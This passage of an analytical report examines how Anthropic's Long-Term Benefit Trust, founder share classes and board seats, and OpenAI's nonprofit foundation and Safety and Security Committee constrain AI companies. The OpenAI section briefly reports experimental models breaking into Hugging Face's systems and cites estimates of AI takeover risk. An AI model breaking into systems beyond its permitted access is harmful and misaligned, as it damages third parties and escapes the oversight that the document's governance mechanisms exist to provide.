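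The best-known listed PBCs faced easier choices than an AI company does. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, names the eyewear company Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software developer Veeva Systems. Veeva went public in 2013 as an ordinary corporation and converted in 2021, so it took on the duty when it already had public investors. All three are much smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. None has a main product that might endanger people who never bought it, and an eyewear company seldom has to withdraw its product to serve the public. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly," and these companies' records provide little evidence of how a PBC would act in that case.

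### Takeovers

The PBC form probably matters most legally when someone offers to buy the company. The law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrated this for Ortutay with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. An ordinary board can reject an offer that it honestly considers too low. Twitter's directors could hardly say this, because Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. If they had refused to sell because they didn't trust Musk to police a public forum, they would, in Gadinis's view, have breached their fiduciary duties. The directors of a PBC could have weighed the effect on users against the price and turned Musk down.

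They could also have weighed it and still sold. A refusal might not have lasted either, because stockholders also elect a PBC's directors. A majority that wanted Musk's money could have elected a board that favored the offer, and that board could then have accepted it or proposed dropping PBC status. The form is therefore more useful to a company already controlled by stockholders who would oppose a hostile bid, but such a company is in less danger from one.

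### How xAI took the form and gave it up

xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation within weeks of its founding in 2023 and gave up the status about a year later. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole." Nevada asks more than Delaware does. The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* describes a yearly assessment and a public report among xAI's new obligations.

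In May 2024 xAI amended its charter to end its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Company Structure and Mandate* (2026), it kept using the label in the lawsuit in which Musk and xAI accused OpenAI of betraying its mission. The change became widely known only about 15 months later, on 25 August 2025, through press coverage and a page by the advocacy group LASST. A month before that, Marquis's essay on the failings of the form had used xAI as a leading example of a PBC. A critic who had studied these companies could not tell that one of them had dropped the status, which suggests that it had produced little that outsiders could see.

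In July 2025 xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card, the safety report that developers usually publish with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasted this with Musk's long-standing warnings about AI. xAI's change of legal form is a poor explanation for the omission, because Musk ran the company before and after the change and no benefit corporation law requires a system card.

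The episode is better evidence of how easily a private company can give up PBC status. A private PBC with a few cooperative investors could do the same thing unnoticed, but Anthropic could not, because a listed company must disclose in public filings what it asks its stockholders to approve.

### Whether permission is enough

Defenders of the form reply that permission to choose safety is valuable even if nobody can compel the choice. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, written by the trust's designers and published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, presents the form as their first step because it lets a board pursue both profit and the mission. Delaware courts have not always allowed this in an ordinary corporation. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a judge struck down a takeover defence that Craigslist's directors had said would protect the classified-advertising site's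 public-service culture. The judge held that directors of a for-profit corporation could not openly pursue a policy of not maximising its value for stockholders. The directors of a PBC can openly act to protect a public-service culture.

Public benefit corporation status could also matter in everyday decisions, because it lets directors state their real reasons. Directors of an ordinary company who hold back a dangerous model are safest if they say the delay protects the brand, but that reasoning gives them no grounds for a later delay that wouldn't help the brand. Directors of a public benefit corporation can say they waited because people might die, which sets a more useful precedent for their staff.

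This gives boards little extra room to delay something by a few months, because the business judgment rule already protects nearly any delay of that length. The PBC form adds most when a board wants to give up money that stockholders will never get back, for example by refusing a generous buyer or keeping a profitable model off the market for years. Those decisions may well matter most in a catastrophe, but stockholders would also fight them hardest.

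McDonnell and Rozenshtein conclude that the form alone has little impact, because a company can use the public interest as a pretext for pursuing profit, and neither the duties nor the disclosure rules would do much to stop it. Some critics go further and think this is the purpose of the form. Dorff, Hicks and Solomon (2021), in *The Future or Fancy?*, describe the charge that it thinly disguises ordinary profit-seeking. That charge fits xAI better than Anthropic, whose decision to add a trust with power over its board is hard to explain if it wanted only the label.

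Marquis would reform PBCs by making them write specific, measurable goals with deadlines into their governing documents, tie bonuses to those goals, and publish yearly reports audited by independent experts. Tallarita doubts that detailed promises would work, because no contract can specify when to fire a chief executive or how to balance business and social needs in unforeseen situations, and a company bound by too many fixed rules could not compete. A company can easily write down a goal such as cutting the carbon emissions from training, one of Marquis's examples, but it is harder to specify in advance whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Dammann thinks any reform is premature, because listed PBCs are new and their charters differ enough for researchers to learn over time which protections work. Waiting is sensible for PBCs that sell eyewear or insurance, but harder to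 justify for companies that expect to build dangerous systems within a few years.

If the board must keep this much discretion, who sits on it matters more than which interests it has to consider. Under the PBC statute alone, stockholders choose the directors, as in an ordinary corporation. McDonnell and Rozenshtein found OpenAI's and Anthropic's own arrangements more promising than the benefit corporation because those arrangements take some or all of that choice away from investors.

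## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

In 2023 Anthropic began giving the power to choose its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a group of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust acts only through those directors, so its power depends on how many board seats it controls and whether anyone can overrule it. Both became less certain when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

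### The 2023 design

Anthropic's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that was due to elect its first director in 2023. In the meantime, Anthropic reworked the structure with the law firm Wilson Sonsini and academics from Yale and Harvard.

The LTBT is a purpose trust, a form that Delaware allows for pursuing a goal rather than holding property for particular people. The trustees must use their powers to make sure that Anthropic strikes the balance that the law requires of a PBC. The beneficiaries of an ordinary trust can sue trustees who mismanage it, but a purpose trust has no beneficiaries, so someone else has to be able to sue. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement wrote on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that Anthropic can do this, as can groups of stockholders who have owned enough stock for long enough, but they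 mention nobody who could sue on the public's behalf.

The trust's main power is the right to elect and remove certain directors, which it holds through Class T, a type of stock that Anthropic created for it. The board then had five seats, and the trust was to elect one director, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money. It would elect a majority within four years. Anthropic phased the right in because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also thought that a young company works best with few people to consult, and that checks matter more once its products affect society.

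Class T also entitles the trustees to advance notice of actions that could change the company substantially. Examples include transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring most of the company's shares, according to loops, who read the charter in force before the listing. The trustees cannot veto such a plan, but before it takes effect they can ask their directors to vote against it, or replace directors who refuse. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can block important decisions. The 2023 accounts describe only indirect influence through directors.

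Most changes to the trust needed the agreement of both the trustees and the stockholders, or of the trustees and the board until the trust could elect a board majority. But a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a failsafe. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because Anthropic expected to need fewer corrections later, when the stakes would be higher. Anthropic did not publish the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large the supermajority had to be.

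### The trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Each term lasts one year. The table draws on Anthropic's announcements, Lichtenberg, and Kahn (2026), *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*.

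| Trustee | Background | Time on the trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Global health and charity evaluation | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of RAND, a policy research institute | Founding trustee, has left |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the charity Evidence Action | Founding trustee, has left |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment research | Founding trustee, has left |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the nonprofit Effective Ventures US | Founding trustee, has left |
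| Richard Fontaine | National security | Joined later, still serving |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Law and international affairs | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economics, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physics | Since October 2026 |

Anthropic describes the trust in its prospectus as a body with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Of the nine people who have served, only Christiano became known for technical AI safety research, and he has since taken a role at the OpenAI Foundation. None of the four current trustees comes from that field.

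Cuéllar's departure raises a different concern, that a trustee who might want a job at Anthropic has a reason to stay on good terms with the managers who could offer it. Anthropic (2026) announced his appointment as a trustee in January, and in August he left to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that he went easy on Anthropic while he was a trustee.

His departure also left two of the five seats empty until Stubbs filled one in October. During that gap, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve special voting rights for the founders, as The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported. This was the biggest change to control of the company since 2023, and it went ahead while the trust had only three members.

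### The directors they chose

The trust's first known choice of director was Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent. He resigned in May 2026 after two years, so he must have joined in about spring 2024, although the original plan was for a first election in 2023. The trust's other directors are Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. When Anthropic announced that Liddell was joining, it did not mention who had appointed him, so loops worked it out by elimination.

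By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, four of which belonged to the trust. But when loops wrote on 7 October, the trust had still not replaced Jay Kreps and had only three directors. The other three were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom the outside investors had elected. The chief executive could break a tie. For more than four months before the listing, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board even if they had all agreed. The trustees could have changed this by filling the seat.

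There is no public record of the trustees removing a director or opposing management. They may have settled disagreements privately, and an effective trust might seldom need to act more visibly. The trust does comment publicly at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), in which the company assesses its own progress. Anthropic plans to publish this report every year, which is more than Delaware law requires.

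### Five classes of stock

Anthropic came to the stock market with five classes of stock.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Right to share in profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | On a few matters only | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders, which has the only share | 50.1% on most matters | No |
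| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The trust, which has the only share | Elects and removes Class T directors | No |

The seven co-founders own about a tenth of the company through their ordinary shares. Their Class F stock gives them a majority of the vote on almost everything stockholders decide, except the election of the trust's directors, and Anthropic cannot dilute that majority by issuing more stock. If they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged, they will own about 2% of the company and still have 50.1% of the vote.

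They can lose that control in two ways. If most of them cannot agree how to vote the Class F share, it follows the split among Class A votes, so the public's majority decides. The share also disappears once fewer than three of the seven have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. Four of them could therefore leave without weakening the control of the other three. After the share disappears, the board will divide into three groups that serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. This would slow a hostile buyer, who could not replace all the directors elected by ordinary stockholders in a single year.

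Class E stock gives employees votes but no money. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. Employees who join a competitor lose their Class E stock, according to Rijo's *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (2026), which examined the contracts Anthropic filed with its prospectus.

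Anthropic has set aside about 5% of its stock, or 846.8 million Class N shares, for a new Public Benefit Fund. The shares were worth about $70 billion at the offering price of $83. Kahn reports that the fund will give to philanthropic organisations and may directly support people harmed by AI, such as workers who lose their jobs to automation. The fund is separate from the trust, and its shares have no votes, so it gives nobody more control of the company.

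At the same price, the founders' pledges come to about $112 billion. The pledges weaken but do not remove the founders' personal motive to put profit first, since the fifth that each would keep was worth about $4 billion. A founder who wants to spend the rest on malaria treatment can also pay for more of it if the share price rises. Founders can also keep voting power over stock they give away. Rijo found that two charities had granted Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their Anthropic shares.

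### Whether the trust controls three seats or four

Accounts of the trust's power over the board differ. The Wall Street Journal reported that the trust chooses four of the seven directors. In November the Associated Press reporter Ortutay wrote that the trust elects three directors directly and the other stockholders, with the founders in the majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which Ortutay expects the founders to control, must consent to that director's appointment or removal.

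On the prospectus's cover page, Anthropic states that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors," who will make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Both accounts fit this wording if the seventh director is a Class T director whom the trust cannot choose alone, an exception that the word "generally" would allow. This reading is probably right, though the cover page does not confirm it. If it is right, the trust fully controls only three of the four Class T seats.

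The exception matters more because Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's founders, sits on the committee. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company," one in which a single holder can choose most of the board. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power to elect directors, and KSL reports that it is using the exemption to put Amodei on the committee. The trust's power over the board therefore allows a founder to help decide who gets the trust's fourth seat.

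### Who can overrule the trust

Before the listing, the failsafe mainly protected investors. The old charter let Anthropic convert the trust's share into ordinary stock only with the trustees' consent, so loops concluded that any way of overriding the trustees must be in the trust agreement, and called on Anthropic to publish it. Anthropic filed that agreement and the founders' agreement with its prospectus on 26 October, three years after announcing the trust.

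The listing shifted the power to overrule the trust towards the founders and employees, who on Mowshowitz's reading can now do so together. Class F shares give the founders 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and their Class A shares bring the total to at least about 55%. Outside investors can no longer win an ordinary stockholder vote against the founders, however many shares they buy.

The lawyers who drafted the failsafe presented it as a way to protect stockholders from trustees who went too far. It now also protects a chief executive and his co-founders from the body that is supposed to be able to replace him. If the founders are united, the trust's survival in a serious conflict probably depends on the employees. They might side with the trustees out of concern about safety, but many of them also own ordinary stock, which could lose value if an important model were delayed for long.

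Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone who doesn't support its mission ends up with the Class T share. The company's directors would still have to follow the provisions on its public benefit purpose.

### A dispute over a release

If the trustees believed that a finished model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei refused to hold it back, they would have no vote on the release. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in ordinary commercial strategy, but that they could make sure its leaders had a reason to test models carefully for catastrophic risks. The trustees could fairly argue that the trust exists for disputes like this one.

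The trustees would start by asking the board to vote. They cannot tell directors how to vote, because directors' fiduciary duties require them to use their own judgement. If the three directors whose seats the trust fully controls want to stop the release and the three elected by other stockholders do not, the seventh director casts the deciding vote.

| Seventh seat | Vote to stop the release | Result |
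| --- | --- | --- |
| Held by someone who agrees with the trustees | 4 to 3 | The board orders a halt |
| Empty | 3 to 3 | The release goes ahead |
| Held by someone who agrees with Amodei | 3 to 4 | The release goes ahead |

A tie is enough for Amodei because the company can release the model unless a majority of the board stops it. If the seventh seat is empty, the trustees can nominate somebody, but the committee can withhold its consent. If the seventh director supports Amodei, the trustees need the committee's consent to remove that person. Law professor Stavros Gadinis told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to try to remove them and "may not be able to remove a majority."

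The trustees might also find that one of their own three directors supports Amodei. They can replace that director without anyone's permission, but finding a suitable person takes time. They left Jay Kreps's seat empty for months, while a company can release a finished model in a day. The trustees therefore have a strong reason to choose directors carefully long before a dispute.

If the board votes 4 to 3 to stop the release and Amodei ignores the decision, the same four directors can dismiss him and appoint someone who will obey. The founders' 50.1% does not help him, because Class F shares carry votes at stockholders' meetings, not on the board. The founders could use those votes to replace the three directors whom ordinary stockholders elect, but those directors already side with Amodei.

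The founders' best response would be to try to overrule the trust, which they could do if they persuaded the employees to join them. They could then try to get a board that would reinstate Amodei. If the employees refused, the dismissal would stand. Unlike the employees who revolted over Sam Altman's dismissal in 2023, Anthropic's employees would have a formal vote. They would lose it if they left for a competitor, so they would have to vote before carrying out any threat to leave.

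Public investors would matter only if no majority of the seven founders could agree. The Class F share would then follow the public's vote, and investors who wanted the revenue might well support Amodei.

The trust is much stronger if it controls four seats outright, because the trustees could fill all four with people who share their view and win every board vote. Amodei would then have to rely on the founders and employees to overrule the trust.

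### Criticisms and replies

The oldest complaint about the trust is that its terms were secret. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay from the website AI Lab Watch, objected that Anthropic cited the trust as a reason to believe it would put safety ahead of profit but kept the terms private. Stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, and outsiders could not tell how easily. Without accusing Anthropic of sabotage, the essay argued that the drafters could leave the trust powerless by accident, because it is hard to design a trust meant to act against people with enormous financial incentives.

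Anthropic answered the essay's complaint about secrecy only when it wanted to sell shares to the public. It still has not shown that the trust can do anything important that the company's stockholders dislike, which was the essay's other objection. The founders now lead those stockholders.

Another criticism is that the trustees know too little about AI. Mowshowitz thinks the LTBT still looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body. This would matter less if the directors they choose had the missing expertise, since trustees don't evaluate models themselves and mainly need good judgement about people. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Narasimhan and Liddell. Narasimhan has useful experience from running a company that has to show regulators its medicines are safe before selling them. But neither man is an AI researcher, so they would need other experts to help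 them challenge a claim by Anthropic's staff that a model was safe enough.

The founders' voting power is harder to judge. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, Anthropic wanted to insulate its leaders from outside shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." Without the founders' Class F shares, people who had just bought stock at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would elect three of the seven directors, and they might later gather enough votes to weaken the trust. A founder who wants to delay a profitable model is safer with Class F.

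This is a good answer to people who mainly fear impatient investors, but it does little for those who fear that the founders will misjudge a risk or that competition will change what they are willing to do. The trust was supposed to make a majority of the board answerable to people outside the company. Protecting the founders from investors did not require also giving them influence over the trust's fourth seat.

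Anthropic's broadest defence is that the trust is an experiment. In 2023 it wrote that such structures are rarely right on the first try and that it was not yet ready to recommend this one to others. A badly designed trust that nobody could change might do real damage, for example if the trustees became incompetent or pursued private aims. Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that argued for Anthropic's model over OpenAI's, even though a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the trust.

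But Anthropic also promised in 2023 that the trust would become harder to change as the technology grew more powerful. It is unclear whether Anthropic has kept that promise. The trust is now much safer from outside investors, but it may be less safe from the founders, who owned too little stock before the listing to overrule it without investors' help.

### The trust and the four questions

The trust can stop the company, but only slowly, and its power is incomplete if Ortutay's account of the seventh seat is right. It is better suited to replacing leaders who have neglected safety for a year than to blocking a release planned for the following week.

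The trustees have broad formal rights to information. They can request any information or resources reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. Anthropic may refuse to protect confidential customer information, for example, or when the cost would far exceed the benefit. These limits are reasonable, but Anthropic first decides whether they apply. The trustees also have to know what to ask for. The known examples of advance notice concern transfers of models and shares, not product releases. A trustee with a full-time job elsewhere could easily hear about a worrying test result too late.

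The best feature of the design is that the trustees gain nothing from a higher share price. They are not fully independent of management, which hired one of them as an executive and which they must consult about new trustees. But they do not have to follow its advice, and neither Anthropic nor its founders can refuse to renew a trustee's one-year term.

The trust is well protected from investors, but not from the founders and employees if they act together. This would change if Class F lapsed. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, because its right to elect directors has no end date. The trustees would then have the independence from management that they lack today. But they would also choose their own successors, and hardly anyone could correct them. McDonnell and Rozenshtein saw the same drawback in boards that nobody can remove.

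## OpenAI's nonprofit control and the attorneys general

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can block a release directly, which Anthropic's trustees cannot do. The committee is part of a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California can sue the charity if it neglects its mission. OpenAI's first restructuring plan would have removed nearly all of this oversight.

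### Three structures

OpenAI started in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do better than people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to help pay for its research and capped what investors could earn. If the cap was 100 times the investment, an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit.

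In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. A public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the business, and the nonprofit would do charitable work in areas such as health care and education. By May 2025 OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), it did so after prompting from the attorneys general of Delaware, Kathy Jennings, and California, Rob Bonta. OpenAI still wanted a new structure, and wrote to Bonta that it had changed its structure over the years to pursue its mission against companies focused on private gain (OpenAI, 2025). It completed the revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

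The table draws mainly on Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), which compares the three structures.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit's board managed the business itself | Stockholders, with the nonprofit in the minority | The Foundation appoints them all |
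| Does profit rank below the mission? | Yes | No. At best, directors would balance the two | Yes on safety and security, otherwise no |
| What the nonprofit owns | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion of stock, or 9–19% | 26%, then worth about $130 billion, plus a right to more stock |
| Who can enforce the mission | The attorneys general, through the nonprofit | Stockholders only | The attorneys general, through the nonprofit and a set of written conditions |

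Whether the nonprofit gained financially depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. As an illustration, this comparison assumes the old caps would have let investors take out $2 trillion in total. If OpenAI paid out $1 trillion over its lifetime, the nonprofit would have received about $20 billion under the old terms, compared with $260 billion from a 26% stake. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the nonprofit would have received about $8 trillion under the old terms, compared with $2.6 trillion from the new stake. OpenAI had presented the caps as protection for the second case, in which one company becomes extraordinarily rich from AGI. Outsiders cannot do this calculation with real figures because OpenAI has not fully disclosed the old caps or the terms on which the nonprofit can get more stock.

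The nonprofit also lost its claim to AGI. Under the old structure, OpenAI reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not include it, so the nonprofit could have decided that AGI should not be sold at all. Now it would have to prevent a sale through a safety decision or by replacing the company's directors. Not For Private Gain called this change "a poignant loss" but accepted that the old arrangement would have been hard to combine with a stock market listing. OpenAI filed for a listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (Condon, 2026).

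### What the attorneys general obtained

Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of any Delaware nonprofit, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. Both could have challenged the restructuring but agreed not to in return for commitments from OpenAI. Not For Private Gain counted 20 of these. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General's Office contains the commitments to California.

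The most important change is to the directors' duties. On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This is much stricter than Delaware's PBC statute, under which directors balance the two. If OpenAI's safety testers ask for three more months with a finished model, the directors may not count lost sales as a reason to refuse.

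Every SSC decision counts as a safety issue, but it is less clear which other decisions do. Not For Private Gain criticized the rule for not explicitly covering lobbying. A contract for computing power would probably also count as ordinary business, even if OpenAI could pay for it only through rapid releases, which would make later safety decisions harder.

Under the second major commitment, the company needs the SSC's approval for actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also order the company to reduce a risk, and it can halt a release even if the model has passed the company's own risk thresholds. *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, describes the committee as having the final say on releases such as the Astra model.

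The memorandum mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal tests. The committee oversees model development, so its power to require "mitigation measures" could reasonably cover closing an unsafe test environment. But the full description of its powers is in an internal document from September 2024, which OpenAI had not published when Not For Private Gain wrote a year later. The memorandum's omission matters because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 were experimental, so holding back a product would not have prevented the attack.

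The third commitment was to partly separate the two boards. The SSC's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend all its meetings and must receive the information its directors regularly get. Within a year, a second Foundation director had to serve only on the Foundation's board.

The Foundation must give California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, or a reduction in its own power to appoint directors. California can hire experts to study the plan at the Foundation's expense. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance. The memorandum does not give Bonta a veto, so he would have to persuade a court to stop a plan he objected to.

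Senior company staff must also be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter, and the memorandum lasts until both sides agree to end it.

One concession requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles by which it will pursue its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promised that if another careful project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. This promise would remove OpenAI's incentive to race. But Not For Private Gain points out that the promise is not legally binding because it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation.

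Bonta was also negotiating for California's economy. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025), he listed OpenAI's promise to stay in the state alongside its promises on safety. A state that wants to keep a large employer has some reason to be lenient with it, although Bonta still sued OpenAI a year later.

### Overlapping boards

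Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to appoint and remove the company's directors is effectively meaningless if the people who sit on both boards are mainly loyal to the company.

OpenAI replies that shared directors keep the mission and commercial success moving together and avoid "fragmented governance." This argument has some merit, because a separate board could be badly informed or spend its time fighting managers over decisions unrelated to safety. The directors' legal duties also conflict less than critics sometimes suggest, because both boards must consider only the mission on a safety question.

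Directors who serve on both boards may not be able to switch between the two roles in practice. A director might spend the morning discussing how to raise revenue before a stock market listing, and the afternoon deciding whether to hold back the product that would raise it. OpenAI's main safeguard is yearly training for these directors, given by the company's own chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

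A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. But the company's board decides who meets this test. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the board will be lenient with directors whose other businesses have dealings with OpenAI.

The Foundation also has a financial interest of its own, a warrant that entitles it to more stock if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold. Its 26% stake was worth $130 billion, which valued OpenAI at about $500 billion, so with the same number of shares the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain fears that the warrant will make the SSC favour speed. The warrant probably gives the Foundation little reason to oppose short delays, because what it receives depends on the share price after 15 years. It would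 have more reason to oppose a long delay if it thought a competitor might use the time to take the market permanently.

Stockholders other than the Foundation can also put pressure on individual company directors. A two-thirds vote of the stock can remove a director, although these holders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. When the restructuring closed, Microsoft held about 27% of the stock, and staff and other investors held 47%, so they would have needed Microsoft to reach two-thirds against the Foundation's wishes. Investors could punish a director for being cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement.

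### Christiano's appointment and the one-year deadline

OpenAI met the deadline for a second Foundation-only director about seven weeks early, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and its SSC on 9 September 2026. But two months earlier, David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined both the Foundation's board and the company's. Between June and September, the number of Foundation directors with no seat on the company's board went from one of eight to two of eleven. The nine who serve on both boards can still outvote the other two on any question that comes before the full Foundation board.

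California's memorandum required "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had written on its website that one of its existing directors would move to serving only on that board. Instead, it recruited a new director, and nobody gave up a seat. This satisfies Delaware's version of the condition, which requires two directors who serve only on the nonprofit's board. It also satisfies California's if "current" means serving at the deadline rather than in October 2025.

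The critics' website *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement, but calls it the bare minimum and suspects it was a public relations move after the Hugging Face attack. The timing does look convenient, but Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI in 2025 for a new director with relevant expertise, because the company had not chosen its existing directors to oversee AI safety. Moving a banker or a lawyer from one board to the other would have helped the committee less.

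Christiano is a credible choice on those grounds. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method of training chatbots on people's judgements. He is also a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation notes that he will recuse himself there from all model evaluations and from matters involving OpenAI, so the government will lose his help with that work.

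Christiano is also openly critical of the industry. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and called the numbers subjective. Two months later, he had raised his one-year estimate to about 10%, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), which also quotes him on the labs' work on new algorithms: "I think they should stop that right now."

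The company is unlikely to have appointed him if it only wanted a quiet committee. But he has one vote, and the committee's explicit power to halt releases may not cover the research that worries him most. He and Kolter are the only members from outside the company's board, so any other members are also directors of the business.

Christiano thinks outsiders should judge AI companies by behaviour they can verify. By that standard, the committee has a short record. The two delays Kolter described in court are the strongest actions it is publicly known to have taken. According to Сизов, Kolter had not commented publicly on the security incidents by September, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of its safety practices after the incidents.

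### Musk's lawsuit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $44 million between 2016 and 2020, tried to enforce its original purpose himself, suing in California state court in February 2024 and again in federal court that August. He accused OpenAI, Altman and other executives of breaking the company's founding agreement by putting profit ahead of safety. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed his claims of false advertising and breach of fiduciary duty but allowed his claims of fraud and unjust enrichment to proceed.

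OpenAI countersued, accusing Musk of trying to slow it down for his own benefit. Musk had an obvious interest in doing so because he owned xAI, a competitor. Shortly before the trial, he asked the court to award any damages to OpenAI's charity and to remove Altman from its board.

On 18 May 2026 the jury rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). It found that he had missed the legal deadline for bringing his claims, so the trial ended without deciding whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. An appeal would have to overturn the finding on timing before a court could reach that question.

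The case also shows why donors are poorly placed to enforce a charity's mission. OpenAI changed gradually over about a decade, and it is hard to say when a change of emphasis became a broken promise. Musk also asked the judge to block the restructuring before it happened, but it was too early for him to show irreparable harm, and in February 2025 she called his claim of such harm a stretch. The jury later found that he had waited too long to sue over what OpenAI had already done.

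An attorney general acts for the public and does not have to be a donor. But Bonta had declined to join Musk's case in 2025, and six months later he settled his own concerns through the memorandum. In the middle of the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked him to reconsider. The coalition argued that the evidence in court showed OpenAI abandoning its mission for profit, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). Bonta had left himself some room to reconsider, since he had agreed not to object on condition that OpenAI had left out no facts material to his review. But unwinding a restructuring after investors have bought stock on the new terms would be much harder than refusing it beforehand.

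### The states respond to the 2026 incidents

Both attorneys general acted after the Hugging Face attack. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported on 2 November that Delaware had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, an order to hand over information. Two weeks later, California sued both the Foundation and the company. A group of states had already subpoenaed OpenAI in June, but that investigation was about the safety of ChatGPT's users.

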